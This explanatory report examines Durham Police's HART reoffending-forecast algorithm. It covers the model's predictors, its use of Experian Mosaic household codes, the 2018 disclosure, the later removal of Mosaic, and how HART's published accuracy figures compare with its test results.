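# Durham Police's HART algorithm and its use of Experian consumer profiles

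## How HART sorted suspects and what Mosaic is

Durham Constabulary, the police force for County Durham and Darlington in north-east England, used a machine-learning model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether people it had arrested would offend again within two years. In April 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that the model's inputs included Mosaic, a classification of British households that the data company Experian sells to marketers and public bodies. According to the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials, the force had paid Experian for the profiles.

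Durham Police developed HART with the criminologist Geoffrey Barnes. His employer, the University of Cambridge, reports that the researchers installed it in mid-2016 with funding from the Monument Trust, a charity. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020. The fullest source on the model's design is an insider's account, a master's thesis by Sheena Urwin, who led the project for the force and whose supervisor was Barnes. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) lists every predictor and describes several cases that the model got wrong.

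### The custody officer's decision and Checkpoint

A custody officer takes charge of suspects whom other officers have arrested and brought to the station. At the end of a suspect's first period in custody, the custody officer decides whether to keep the suspect there or grant bail, with or without conditions. The officer may prosecute, take no further action, or choose an out-of-court disposal, a way of dealing with an offence without a trial, such as a caution. Before HART, officers had a "gravity matrix", a document for grading the seriousness of the present offence. It did not forecast later offences, and Urwin thought it unclear whether officers consulted it at all.

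HART classed each suspect as high, moderate or low risk. High risk meant a forecast of a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, attempted murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence. Moderate risk meant only non-serious offending, and low risk meant no offending. Among the past cases Barnes used to build the model, about 11% ended in a serious offence, 49% in only non-serious offending and 40% in no offence.

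In practice, an "offence" meant an arrest in Durham's own records, as Urwin's case studies show. One man counted as a serious offender because police had arrested him for rape, although they took no further action. Another also counted as a serious offender, although a court found him not guilty of arson and wounding. A third man accepted a caution for criminal damage but counted as having committed no offence, because he had come to the station voluntarily and had not been arrested.

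The moderate class mattered most to suspects because those placed in it could be offered Checkpoint, Durham's rehabilitation scheme. Checkpoint defers prosecution if the suspect agrees to a four-month contract with up to five conditions. During the contract, the suspect works with a "navigator", a caseworker who arranges help with problems such as drink, drugs, debt or housing. Suspects who complete the contract avoid a criminal conviction, but those who break it can be prosecuted for the original offence.

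Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award*, a 2019 entry for an American policing prize, sets out who could join. The suspect had to be an adult living in the force area who was not on bail or under a court order. The offence had to be local, no more than three months old, on an approved list and suitable for a magistrates' court. There also had to be an admission or enough evidence to charge. Finally, the suspect had to "score moderate on the forecasting model". This excluded people in the high and low classes, as the WIRED UK article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* states explicitly.

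A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint but did not guarantee a place. Durham was testing the scheme in a trial that randomly assigned eligible suspects to either Checkpoint or the ordinary process. A suspect whom the model wrongly rated high or low lost the chance of a place.

It is harder to establish what usually happened to the low-risk group. The custody officer could still choose any of the ordinary options, from no further action to a charge. Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award* of 2017, an earlier entry for the same prize, says low-level offenders often received a caution or a fixed penalty notice, which is a set fine without a court hearing. This is weak evidence at best, because "low-level" there refers to minor offending, not to HART's forecast. Urwin describes three men arrested in 2013, before HART was in use, whom the model would have rated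 low risk. One received an out-of-court disposal for common assault. Police took no further action against the other two, one arrested for theft and the other for drink-driving. Urwin chose these cases because the forecasts turned out wrong, so they are a poor guide to the whole group. Some low-risk suspects may also have entered Checkpoint through a separate strand for first-time offenders and people who attended interviews voluntarily, which had taken 686 participants by March 2019.

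### How the model reached a forecast

HART was a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Barnes built it from about 104,000 custody events in the five years from 2008 to 2012, each a decision by a Durham custody officer after an arrest. For every event, he also had the force's record of what the person did in the following two years. A person arrested five times supplied five events. Once HART was running, each new arrest likewise brought a new forecast, since the suspect might by then be older, live elsewhere or have a longer record.

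The model made its forecast from 34 predictors, or pieces of information about the suspect. Urwin's list divides as follows.

| Kind of information | Predictors | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 2 | Age at arrest; gender |
| Present arrest | 3 | Number of offences; whether any was violent; whether any was a property offence |
| Age at first offence | 6 | Any offence; violent, sexual, weapon, drug and property offences |
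| Number of earlier offences | 11 | Any offence; murder (including attempts); serious, violent, sexual, sex offender register, weapon, firearm, drug, drug distribution and property offences |
| Years since latest offence | 7 | Any offence; serious, violent, sexual, weapon, drug and property offences |
| Earlier custody | 2 | Number of custody events; years since the latest |
| Police intelligence | 1 | Number of reports about the suspect |
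| Home address | 2 | Outward postcode; Mosaic code |

Twenty-six of the 34 predictors concern earlier offences or custody. Race is not on the list. The intelligence predictor counted reports without regard to whether they rested on good evidence or rumour. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), which Urwin and Barnes co-wrote, adds that the predictors came only from data held in Durham's own systems, so the forecast did not use convictions that appeared only in another force's files or on the Police National Computer.

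A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of questions. In an invented example, the first question might be whether the suspect is under 25. If so, the next might be whether he has more than three earlier violent offences; if not, it might be how long ago he was last in custody. Each answer leads to another question until the chain ends in one of the three classes. The software searches the past events for the questions that best separate people with different outcomes. This lets a tree capture relationships that are not straight lines. For example, a few years' difference in age may matter a good deal among young suspects and very little among old ones.

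A single decision tree tends to fit the quirks of the cases it was grown from. Barnes's model had 509 trees, each grown from random selections of events and predictors so that they did not all make the same mistakes. Oswald and colleagues counted more than 4.2 million decision points in total, or roughly 8,250 per tree. No predictor has a fixed weight in a model of this kind. The Mosaic code could affect the result on one branch, say for young men with short records, and not be used on another. Barnes and the force also weighted the model to err towards overestimating a suspect's risk rather than rating a dangerous suspect as low risk.

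For each new suspect, every tree used its own set of questions to produce one vote for high, moderate or low risk. The class with the most votes became the forecast, even without a majority. In one of Urwin's cases, the forecast was low risk, with 198 votes for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high.

The vote was far more lopsided for a 24-year-old man whom Durham police arrested for assault in 2013. He had first come to their attention at 17. His record held 20 earlier offences, including 4 violent and 12 property offences, along with 16 earlier custody events and 22 intelligence reports. Of the 509 trees, 414 (81%) voted high, 87 moderate and 8 low, so the forecast was high risk. It proved correct, as he committed a murder 545 days later and was convicted of it.

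That 81% measures how far the trees agreed, not the chance of a serious offence, and the weighting had already biased the trees towards caution. Urwin picked the case by hand and ran the forecast afterwards on old data, so no custody officer had the forecast in 2013. The thesis gives the man's record but not his postcode or Mosaic code, so the example explains the voting but cannot show what his address contributed.

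### What Mosaic is

Mosaic sorts households into types that share demographic traits and lifestyles. It originated in Richard Webber's work on urban deprivation, which grouped neighbourhoods by their social character. Companies can use the same technique to find customers, and Mosaic is now the most widely used of several such products from Experian.

Experian builds Mosaic from three levels of data: facts and estimates about individuals and households, information about properties, and totals for areas such as postcodes or towns. The sources include the census, the Land Registry and the company's own marketing database, which links information to the names and addresses of UK adults. Experian gets those names and addresses from other data suppliers, public records and its credit bureau. Statistical software then groups people who are likely to resemble one another, and Experian assigns every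 household in the country to one of the resulting types. The edition now on sale uses the 2021 census, so the edition HART used must have relied on older data.

Some of the data in Mosaic is estimated from what Experian knows about other people, for example from consumer surveys. Experian invites people to look up their own Mosaic profile and warns them that parts of it will be wrong. A household's type describes what people at that kind of address are likely to be like, so the person who lives there may be quite different.

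Leeds Observatory's *Introduction to Experian Mosaic customer segmentation*, a guide from a city council that uses the product, describes a version with 15 groups divided into 66 types. "Country Living" consists of well-off rural homeowners, most with at least two cars, in areas with the lowest crime rate of any group. "Urban Cohesion" covers settled families in multicultural suburbs, where many residents are of South Asian origin. The written portraits of each group also cover smoking, diet, internet use, reliance on state benefits and fear of crime. Other Mosaic labels later caused offence when the public learned they were used in policing.

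These portraits describe local crime, but the level of crime in an area is a poor guide to who commits it. The highly paid professionals in the "City Prosperity" group, who live mostly in London, have the highest levels of reported crime around them of any group. Robbery and vehicle crime are especially common near their homes, but nothing in the portrait suggests that they are responsible.

Most uses of Mosaic and Experian's related models don't involve suspects. A holiday company can find the households in Newcastle most likely to want a weekend in Paris, and a restaurant chain can look for a district where many families eat out. Public bodies and charities use the same methods to decide where help should go. The National Literacy Trust worked with Experian to find the areas with the worst literacy problems, and the charity StepChange worked with it to find people struggling with debt.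 In these cases, a wrong guess about a household usually leads to an irrelevant leaflet or a badly placed service.

### From an address to one predictor

Custody staff recorded each suspect's address at the time of arrest. Durham's data for HART included the full postcode and a Mosaic code, which labels the type attached to that address. Urwin describes it as a "socio-geo-demographic code" but does not name Experian or specify whether the force matched codes to individual households or to whole postcodes. A postcode usually covers a number of homes, so a postcode-level match would give all of them the same code.

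The model kept separate categories for only the 28 most common codes in County Durham, and presumably grouped the rest into a remainder category. The other address predictor worked similarly. It kept 25 outward postcodes (the first half of a postcode, such as DH1) and put all other addresses into a few catch-all categories. Both predictors were categorical, meaning their labels had no order. A tree could split suspects by whether their code belonged to a certain set, but not by whether it was higher or lower than another.

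HART received only the Mosaic code, not the data Experian had used to build it. Its trees could not use a suspect's income, housing or shopping, and Experian's names and descriptions for the types had no effect on the forecast. The trees learned from Durham's past cases how often people with a given code, age and criminal record had returned to custody.

Experian's code still gave HART a summary of the social and economic traits of the people likely to live at a suspect's address. It was also more specific than the outward postcode, which covers a whole district. Two suspects of the same age and gender, with identical records and homes in the same part of Durham, could therefore receive different votes if Experian had placed their addresses in different types.

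## What the documents revealed, and how Durham Police and Experian responded

Big Brother Watch published *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* on 6 April 2018, the year after Durham's custody officers began using HART. Its findings draw on a register of police contracts, Urwin's thesis and Experian's sales material. The group described some of these documents as "obtained", but its footnotes give a web address for each. Anyone who had read the thesis's appendix alongside the contracts register could have made the connection earlier.

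### The payment and the predictor

The register came from Durham's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who sets the force's budget. It records payments of £45,913 to Experian, including £25,913 for Mosaic. It is unclear what the other £20,000 bought. Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, a later submission to a parliamentary committee, describes the whole sum as the price of licensing Experian's services. The register shows that Durham Police bought Mosaic, but not what the force used it for.

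Urwin's thesis links Mosaic to HART. An appendix lists all 95 variables in the data used to test the model, including "CustodyMosaicCode" and "CustodyMosaicCodeTop28", which covers only the 28 most common codes. Asterisks mark the shortened version as a predictor, and a second appendix includes it in a list of the 34 predictors. This is strong evidence because Urwin led the project and wrote the thesis for examiners 16 months before the controversy, when he had no reason to exaggerate the role of a commercial product.

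Neither entry mentions Experian, so the thesis alone does not show whose Mosaic it was. The register strongly suggests it was Experian's, and Urwin confirmed this in the force's reply to the disclosure.

### Where the labels came from

The most quoted details came from Experian's publications. A 2016 brochure for public bodies names the Mosaic types, including "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Dependent Greys". According to a longer guide from 2017, people in the "Asian Heritage" type live as extended families in cheap Victorian terraces, and those with jobs mostly do low-paid work in transport or food service. The guide describes "Disconnected Youth" as keen texters on low wages, and "Low Income Workers" as people with few qualifications who watch a lot of television.

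The guide also links types to first names. It associates Liam and Chelsea with "Disconnected Youth", and Terrence and Denise with "Low Income Workers". It associates Stacey with "Families with Needs", who receive a range of benefits, and Abdi and Asha with "Crowded Kaleidoscope", multicultural families in overcrowded flats.

All this shows how Experian described its types to customers. It is weaker evidence about Durham's suspects, because Urwin does not identify the 28 codes that HART kept. They were almost certainly types rather than Mosaic's broader groups, since the version on sale in 2018 had only 15 groups. That version had 66 types, so more than half of them would have had no category of their own in the model. "Asian Heritage" may well have been one of these, because Experian applied the label to neighbourhoods with a strong South Asian tradition, and Urwin reports that 97% of the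 people arrested in Durham were white. "Disconnected Youth" and "Families with Needs" seem likelier to have been among the 28, though both suggestions are guesses.

HART did not use a suspect's name as a predictor, so it did not treat a man as riskier for being called Liam. Names may still have mattered earlier, by helping to determine the Mosaic type that Experian assigned to an address. A 2014 Experian presentation lists personal and family names linked to ethnicity among the data behind Mosaic, but how much they counted is not known.

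### How much of Experian's data reached HART

Big Brother Watch reported that Durham had paid for "postcode stereotypes built on 850 million pieces of information" to feed into an AI tool. It said the information included family composition, occupation, benefits, health data, exam results, gas and electricity use, and the ratio of gardens to buildings. Experian had also taken data from the property site Rightmove and from Emma's Diary, a website that advises pregnant women and new parents.

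The opening sentence is accurate, since the 850 million items went into Mosaic and a Mosaic code went into HART. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that the police model held all 850 million items, or at least those about the suspect. The technology site Gizmodo reprinted the list and said that these data points were "now included in HART" and that the model could make sensitive inferences about every part of a suspect's life. HART could not make such inferences because it received only the Mosaic code.

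Some of the listed data did not describe individual households, even in the form Experian held. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham* (2018), a companion article from the same day, quotes the 2014 presentation in more detail. The figures for child benefit, tax credits and income support are totals for small census areas, which typically have about 1,500 residents. Experian could therefore use them without seeing a suspect's own benefit record. The list does not give this detail for the health data. No published document shows that a suspect's health or benefit records entered HART.

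### The developers' account of their data

The disclosure was awkward for HART's developers because they had described its data as limited to the force's own systems. In a passage on the model's limitations, Urwin described it as "utilising only Durham Constabulary data from its own recording systems". Oswald and colleagues wrote in a 2017 executive summary that the predictors would "remain limited to those held within Durham Constabulary systems" for the time being.

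Both passages are about information missing from the model, mainly criminal records held by other forces or in national databases. The words "held within" allow a generous reading, in which the Mosaic code became Durham's own data once the force had bought it and stored it with suspects' addresses. Urwin's sentence is harder to defend because the code came from Experian, not from police records.

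Urwin probably did not mean to hide the code, since the thesis lists it in two appendices. But someone who read only the main text or the summary could reasonably have believed that no outside company had contributed anything. The full draft of the 2017 paper made this misunderstanding more likely by referring to HART's "two postcode predictors". Urwin's list has only two predictors based on the suspect's address, so one of these must have been the Mosaic code.

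Journalists repeated the same account. In 2017, the Independent's *Durham Police to use AI to predict future crimes of suspects* described a system that was trained on Durham Constabulary data and would also consider gender and postcode. Shortly before the disclosure, the WIRED UK article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reported that HART contained only data held by the force.

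### The replies from Durham and Experian

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called it "chilling" that a credit-checking company collected and sold such profiles. She said it was "truly dystopian" for police to use these "crude and offensive" profiles in decisions about people's freedom, and compared Experian's methods to going through people's bins. Big Brother Watch also wanted Parliament to amend the Data Protection Bill, then under debate, so that a human would always make decisions affecting people's rights. BBC News covered the story under the headline "Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling" (Big Brother Watch, *BBC News Online*, 2018).

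Urwin, by then the force's head of criminal justice, replied on its behalf. Urwin said Durham had bought the public-sector edition of Mosaic to understand its communities and engage with them better, and that the data had helped. HART, Urwin said, had begun as a research project with Cambridge to see whether the force could predict reoffending and offer people suitable support. Urwin confirmed the main finding: "One of the variables used in the initial model was the Mosaic code." Urwin added that the final decision remained with the custody sergeant, who had to apply the Policing and Crime Act 2017 and the Bail Act 1976.

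The explanation about community engagement is plausible. *Data scores as governance*, a 2018 report from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, describes how Experian set out in the early 2000s to sell Mosaic to councils, hospitals, fire services and police forces. By 2006, up to 100 public bodies were attending its annual conferences on the subject. At one, Thames Valley Police spoke about using Mosaic for road safety.

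The London Fire Brigade had combined Mosaic with its own records to make predictions before Durham Police did. It compared past fires with the Mosaic groups in each borough to find the kinds of household most at risk. This narrowed its attention from about 3.5 million homes to some 630,000 in priority postcodes.

Urwin explained why the force bought Mosaic, a product meant for communicating with residents, but not why the project team used it in HART to help forecast the crimes of individual suspects. The phrase "initial model" might suggest that the force had already moved on to another version, but Urwin did not say so.

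An Experian spokesman told the engineering magazine E&T that most of the information in Mosaic came from consumer surveys and public data. The spokesman said Experian built the types from "anonymised, aggregated data" and never shared factual information about individuals with any organisation. A blog, World Conspiracies News (2018), reposted the E&T article as *Big Brother Watch highlights police force's 'chilling' use of Experian's profiling tool*.

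The point about sharing fits the evidence from Durham, where HART received codes. The claim about anonymised data is more doubtful. *Data scores as governance* reports that the census supplied 28% of the data behind Mosaic in 2014. Mosaic also draws on a marketing database that covered 49 million adults, by Experian's account, and included 30 million email addresses and 19 million mobile numbers.

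Emma's Diary was one of the sources on Big Brother Watch's list. That same year, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, fined the company behind Emma's Diary £140,000 for not properly telling its users what would happen to their data. The case was about data that the Labour Party had acquired through Experian and did not involve Durham. But *Data scores as governance* concludes that this was apparently the same data that Experian had listed as a source for Mosaic.

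### Why Durham dropped Mosaic

On 14 June 2019 Big Brother Watch (2019) announced that Durham had dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the disclosure, by about 27 April 2018. The group had learned this through what it called a long "Freedom of Information battle" over a request for the force's records. It presented the news as a victory, writing that the police had "heeded our calls".

There is little doubt that Durham removed Mosaic. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, reported in June 2019 that the force said it had stopped including it. The article came out the week after a Law Society report on algorithms in criminal justice, which SCL's *"Uncritical reliance on technology" could lead to wrong decisions in criminal justice* (2019) dates to 4 June. So the force's confirmation became public at about the same time as Big Brother Watch's announcement.

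The date of the removal and the reason for it are less certain. Big Brother Watch neither quotes nor reproduces the records it received, so the "three weeks" can't be checked against them. The Law Gazette gives neither a date nor a reason. As for the "calls", the group's two articles of April 2018 address their demands to Parliament and do not ask Durham to stop using Mosaic, although their harsh criticism implied that it should.

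Before the disclosure, Durham was also planning to change HART's address data. In a 2017 draft, Oswald, Urwin and their colleagues wrote that the developers were refreshing the model with newer data, "with an aim of removing one of the two postcode predictors". If the predictor to be removed was the Mosaic code, the force already planned to drop it, and Big Brother Watch deserves little credit.

WIRED UK reported in *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* that the force was removing the other one, the "primary postcode field", which held the first four characters of the postcode. Durham would therefore have dropped the suspect's outward postcode, which gives the district, and kept the Experian code. A note at the foot of the article dates a change to its headline to 1 March 2017, but the year must be a mistake for 2018, because the article quotes the draft from September 2017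 and evidence that Urwin gave to MPs that December. *AI profiling*, a comment by the criminologist Mike Rowe (2018), supports the later year, because it discusses the change to the algorithm and appeared on 9 March 2018, four weeks before the disclosure.

WIRED UK may have misidentified the predictor. It gives no source for the identification, and Durham had not answered its questions when the article was published. In April, Big Brother Watch pointed out that the draft did not specify which predictor would be removed.

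One concern in the draft, however, fits the outward postcode better than the Mosaic code. The draft warned that police might concentrate on the postcode areas with the highest forecasts, make more arrests there and so add more arrests from those areas to the data for the next version of the model. A force can send extra patrols to DH1 much more easily than to every address with a particular Mosaic code.

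The speed of the removal is a reason to be cautious about Big Brother Watch's claim. Durham could not simply delete a predictor from a finished random forest, because many of the trees would already use it. The force would have had to grow new trees, or enter the same code for every suspect so that the predictor no longer distinguished between them. Three weeks is not long for a police force to rebuild and check a model. But the developers had been working on a new version since 2017, so one without Mosaic may have been nearly ready. The force may also have changed its mind about which address predictor to remove. If it had removed both, HART would have had no information about where suspects lived.

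The disclosure probably caused Durham to drop Mosaic, or at least to drop it sooner. The Mosaic code had been in the model from the start, the only removal reported beforehand was of a different predictor, and Durham removed Mosaic within weeks of bad national publicity. This argument depends heavily on timing, and the released records could still show it to be wrong. Big Brother Watch did not prompt the force's first doubts about address data, which the draft had set out the year before.

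Durham Police kept using HART for more than two years after Mosaic was removed. In its written evidence to Parliament, which dates from July 2021 at the earliest, the group still describes Mosaic in the present tense as one of HART's variables.

### Experian's new names

In the same announcement of June 2019, Big Brother Watch reported that Experian had renamed several of its types.

| Name in 2018 | Name by June 2019 | Change in the description |
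|---|---|---|
| Asian Heritage | Large Family Living | A "strong South Asian tradition" became a "strong community identity" |
| Disconnected Youth | Youthful Endeavours | None |
| Crowded Kaleidoscope | City Diversity | Overcrowded multicultural households became households in busy suburbs with many nationalities |
| Childcare Squeeze | Economical Families | Families struggling to cover their expenses became families who budget carefully |

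Big Brother Watch called the change cosmetic, and the descriptions support this. It implied that its investigation had prompted the new names, but acknowledged that Experian had revised its classifications many times before. It quoted no explanation from the company.

Experian had softened its labels before anyone objected to HART. According to *Data scores as governance*, the 2003 edition had separate names for public-sector customers, who were expected to find the commercial ones less acceptable. For instance, "Welfare Borderline" became a long phrase about people in social housing with uncertain employment. Experian dropped the separate names in the 2014 edition, and from then on police forces and councils saw the same labels as retailers.

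Experian did not accept that the old names were offensive. In 2018 its spokesman told E&T that they were "built on information, not on stereotypes". When Carlo repeated the complaint in 2019, the Law Gazette reported Experian's reply that Mosaic used more than 450 variables from proprietary, public and trusted outside sources. Experian was defending the accuracy of the types, but Carlo objected partly to the wording of their names, which could be insulting even if the data were excellent.

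Experian continued to do business with the police after the episode. In a text for a 2025 police conference, it said it supported over 95% of UK forces. The tools it offered them included "segmentation", the industry's term for sorting people into types, as Mosaic does.

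## How accurate HART was and how much it was used

Durham's developers tested HART three times. Urwin ran the model on arrests from 2013, then compared its forecasts with those of custody officers in late 2016. Barnes later compared the model's and the officers' forecasts with what suspects went on to do. In all three tests, HART made its forecasts before the force removed the Mosaic code.

### The test on arrests from 2013

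A model usually does better on the cases used to build it than on new ones. Urwin therefore ran HART on all 14,882 custody events that Durham recorded in 2013, the year after the original data ended, and compared each forecast with the suspect's arrests over the next two years.

HART was right in 62.8% of the 14,882 cases in Urwin's test. When Barnes built the model, he estimated its accuracy at 68.5% by testing each tree on events he had held back from it. The table shows how the forecasts in Urwin's test turned out, as percentages of all cases.

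| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Only non-serious offending | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.26% | 10.01% | 2.23% | 18.49% |
| Moderate risk | 4.88% | 32.53% | 13.55% | 50.95% |
| Low risk | 0.73% | 5.81% | 24.02% | 30.55% |
| Total | 11.86% | 48.35% | 39.79% | 100% |

HART gave a high-risk rating in only 931 (52.75%) of the roughly 1,765 cases where the person went on to commit a serious offence, compared with Barnes's estimate of 72.6%. It rated most of the others moderate risk.

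Only 33.8% of HART's high-risk forecasts were correct. Of the roughly 2,750 suspects with that rating, about 1,490 committed only non-serious offences and 332 committed no offence. Low-risk forecasts were correct 78.6% of the time.

Urwin attributed part of the fall in accuracy to the growing share of violence and sexual offences in recorded crime after 2013. HART counted almost all sexual offences as serious. But this change can't explain much by itself, because the proportion of cases that ended in a serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%.

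Barnes's first estimate was probably also too high. A tree might be trained on one of a person's arrests and tested on another from a few weeks later, with almost the same outcome. Urwin's test reduced this problem but did not remove it. Someone arrested in December 2012 and again in January 2013 appeared in both datasets, and the two follow-up periods overlapped by about 23 months. On people new to the model, HART might have scored below 62.8%.

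### The weighting of errors

The low success rate of high-risk forecasts was partly deliberate. The builders of a random forest can treat some mistakes as worse than others, and Durham most wanted to avoid a low forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence. Urwin calls forecasts that were too low "dangerous" errors and those too high "cautious" errors. In the 2013 test, 25.8% of all forecasts were too high and 11.4% were too low.

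Big Brother Watch objected that this gave HART a strong tendency to misjudge suspects. It also doubted that officers would feel free to overrule a high-risk forecast, since the model was supposed to alert them to dangers they had missed. The developers acknowledged the choice, calling HART "a real example of a value-judgement built into an algorithm" in a passage that Big Brother Watch quoted.

"Not all errors are equal," Urwin said in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. A forecast that was too low could mean a new victim of a serious crime. Urwin wrote in a thesis that a forecast that was too high meant intensive police attention for the suspect and wasted police resources, but accepted that some people would object to overestimating risk on purpose.

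Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, argue that the right balance depends on what a forecast leads to. False alarms may be acceptable if they bring someone extra protection, but not if they keep a suspect locked up before trial. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Urwin told MPs in December 2017 that HART was meant to support decisions about rehabilitation, despite public talk of bail and custody.

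This makes the weighting harder to defend. A wrong high-risk forecast could keep a suspect out of Checkpoint, which is a greater loss than some unnecessary police attention. Durham most wanted to avoid giving future serious offenders a low forecast, but that error had little bearing on Checkpoint because a low forecast also ruled a suspect out. A wrong moderate forecast could let these offenders in, and HART gave them nearly seven times as many moderate forecasts as low ones.

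Urwin also wrote that HART "became more cautious" with the new cases, but a finished random forest cannot adapt to new data. HART did rate slightly more people high risk in 2013, but it also missed more of the serious offenders. Barnes's original estimate implied 2.8 wrong high-risk forecasts for every serious offender whom HART failed to rate high risk. In the 2013 test the ratio was 2.2, so the model was less cautious on this measure.

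### The "98%" claim

The University of Cambridge reported that HART was "98% accurate" at avoiding the most dangerous error. The figure comes from the low-risk row of the table. HART rated 30.55% of cases low risk, and 0.73% of all cases had a low-risk forecast followed by a serious offence. These errors made up 2.4% of low-risk forecasts, so nearly 98% of those forecasts avoided the error.

That is a real achievement, but a smaller one than it sounds, because serious offences followed only 11.9% of all arrests. Labelling randomly chosen suspects low risk would have scored 88% on the same measure.

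The measure also leaves out how many serious offenders HART wrongly rated low. They made up 0.73% of all cases, while 11.86% of all cases ended in a serious offence. HART therefore gave its lowest risk rating to about 6.2%, or one in 16, of the people who went on to commit serious offences.

Some news reports overstated the model's accuracy even more. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* stated that low-risk forecasts were right 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88% of the time. The correct figures were 78.6% and 33.8%. The 88% appears to be the share of high-risk suspects who committed any new offence, since 12.06% of them committed none. That share counts a forecast of a serious offence, such as murder or robbery, as correct even if police later arrest the suspect only for a minor one, such as shoplifting.

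### HART and the custody officers

HART's low accuracy might still be an improvement if custody officers' forecasts were less accurate. From 20 September to 9 November 2016, Durham asked its officers whether police in the force area would arrest each adult suspect for a new offence within two years and, if so, whether any of the offences would be serious. HART also made a forecast for each suspect, which the officer could not see.

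Urwin compared 888 pairs of forecasts by officers and the model and found that they agreed 56% of the time. Both rated most suspects as moderate risk, so they would have agreed about 45% of the time by chance alone.

HART and the officers disagreed most about which suspects were high risk. HART rated 134 suspects high risk, but the officers agreed on only 14 of them (10%), rating 102 moderate and 18 low. The officers gave 57 high ratings in all, less than half as many as HART.

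Urwin suspected that officers chose moderate risk to avoid a serious mistake in either direction. Oswald and colleagues reported 55.5% agreement in early results from the same exercise, and also wrote that officers avoided high and low forecasts. Urwin's figures support this only for high risk, since officers rated 30% of suspects low risk, slightly more than HART's 28%.

Urwin said in UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* that it would take two years to know accurately how effective the system was. The public did not see any results until January 2022, when Thompson reported Barnes's preliminary findings. The results covered people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017, each followed for two years.

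HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and the officers' 52.2%. Thompson does not give the number of cases, and the 1.6-point gap could be due to chance unless there were several thousand. HART did clearly better with low-risk forecasts, getting 78.8% right compared with the officers' 66.5%. This is the best evidence that the model could add something to an officer's judgement.

Another result is hard to believe as reported. According to Thompson, of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, HART rated 89.8% as high risk and officers rated 81.2% as high risk. But officers rated only 6.4% of all suspects as high risk in the 2016 comparison. If about 12% of suspects committed serious offences, as in 2013, officers could have identified little more than half of them even if every high-risk rating had been correct.

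The figure may instead be the share of serious offenders whom HART rated high or moderate (94% in 2013), or the share of high-risk suspects who committed any new offence (88%). Barnes was due to publish a full report that would presumably settle this, but it does not seem to have appeared.

HART's overall accuracy was 9 points lower than in the 2013 test. One likely reason is that the model's data was old, ending in 2012. How police treated suspects could also have affected the results. In evidence to MPs in April 2017, Oswald and Urwin pointed out that a person sent to prison has no chance to reoffend, so nobody can tell whether a high-risk forecast was right. Similarly, if the Checkpoint scheme leads someone to stop offending, a moderate-risk forecast that was reasonable at the time counts as an error.

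All these results come from people involved in the project. Urwin and Barnes were testing their own model, so the 2013 test, which the University of Cambridge called "independent", was independent only in its data. Kent and colleagues recommend that police forces have someone other than a tool's developers assess it. No outside group seems to have done this for HART.

### The comparison with a coin

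HART chose between three outcomes, so random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. In 2022, Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* described an accuracy of 53.8% as no better than "flipping a coin", a comparison that would be fair if there had been two outcomes.

A tougher comparison is with giving every suspect the most common rating, "moderate". That would have scored 48% in 2013, when HART scored 62.8%. Thompson does not report how many suspects in the later trial fell into each class, but if the proportions were the same as in 2013, HART's score of 53.8% was less than 6 points better. Rating everyone "moderate" would be no use for choosing whom to admit to Checkpoint, but the comparison shows that an overall score of 53.8% proves little. Fair Trials therefore had good reason to be unimpressed, although it chose the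 wrong comparison.

### Mosaic's effect on the forecasts

To measure what Mosaic added, the developers would have had to build a second version of HART without it and run both versions on the same cases. Urwin's thesis reports no such comparison. It charts the influence of only two predictors, the suspect's age at arrest and age at first offence. The summary by Oswald and colleagues does not rank the predictors by importance.

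Urwin tested whether forecasts varied with the outward postcode and found that they did. The chi-squared value was 1,611, when around 54 would be normal if the two were unrelated, though such a large value partly reflects the size of the sample. The strength of the relationship works out at 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

This did not test the Mosaic code. It does not even show that the postcode itself changed anyone's forecast, because the people police arrest in one district may be younger or have longer records than those in another.

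Criminal records probably influenced HART's ratings far more than Mosaic did, so the Mosaic code probably made little difference to overall accuracy. In the 2013 data, suspects whom HART rated low had an average of 0.6 earlier offences, compared with 20 for those rated moderate and 32 for those rated high. Mosaic may have mattered more for people arrested for the first time, since most of HART's predictors concerned a criminal history they did not have.

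Even a weak predictor could change HART's forecast when the vote was close. IBTimes UK's *AI to help UK police decide whether to remand or release* reported that HART's creators said gender and postcode alone were not enough to affect the decision. But one suspect in the 2013 data received 248 votes for high risk and 242 for moderate, and police did not arrest this person again in the next two years. If a different Mosaic code had moved four votes from high to moderate, the forecast would have been moderate risk, as Checkpoint required.

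### How many people HART assessed

Durham used HART to assess 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021, according to figures Fair Trials obtained through a freedom of information request. The published breakdown is 12,262 moderate forecasts, 7,111 low and 3,292 high. These add up to 22,665, which is 400 more than the stated total, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Either way, about 15% of the forecasts were high risk.

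Durham recorded 14,882 custody events in 2013 alone. Unless arrests later fell sharply, HART assessed only a minority of the people brought into custody.

Fair Trials wrote that people rated high risk were likely to have been prosecuted instead of offered rehabilitation. This may be true of many, but some would have been ineligible for Checkpoint whatever HART forecast, because of their offence or because they were already on bail. The force has not released figures on how many people it prosecuted or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment.

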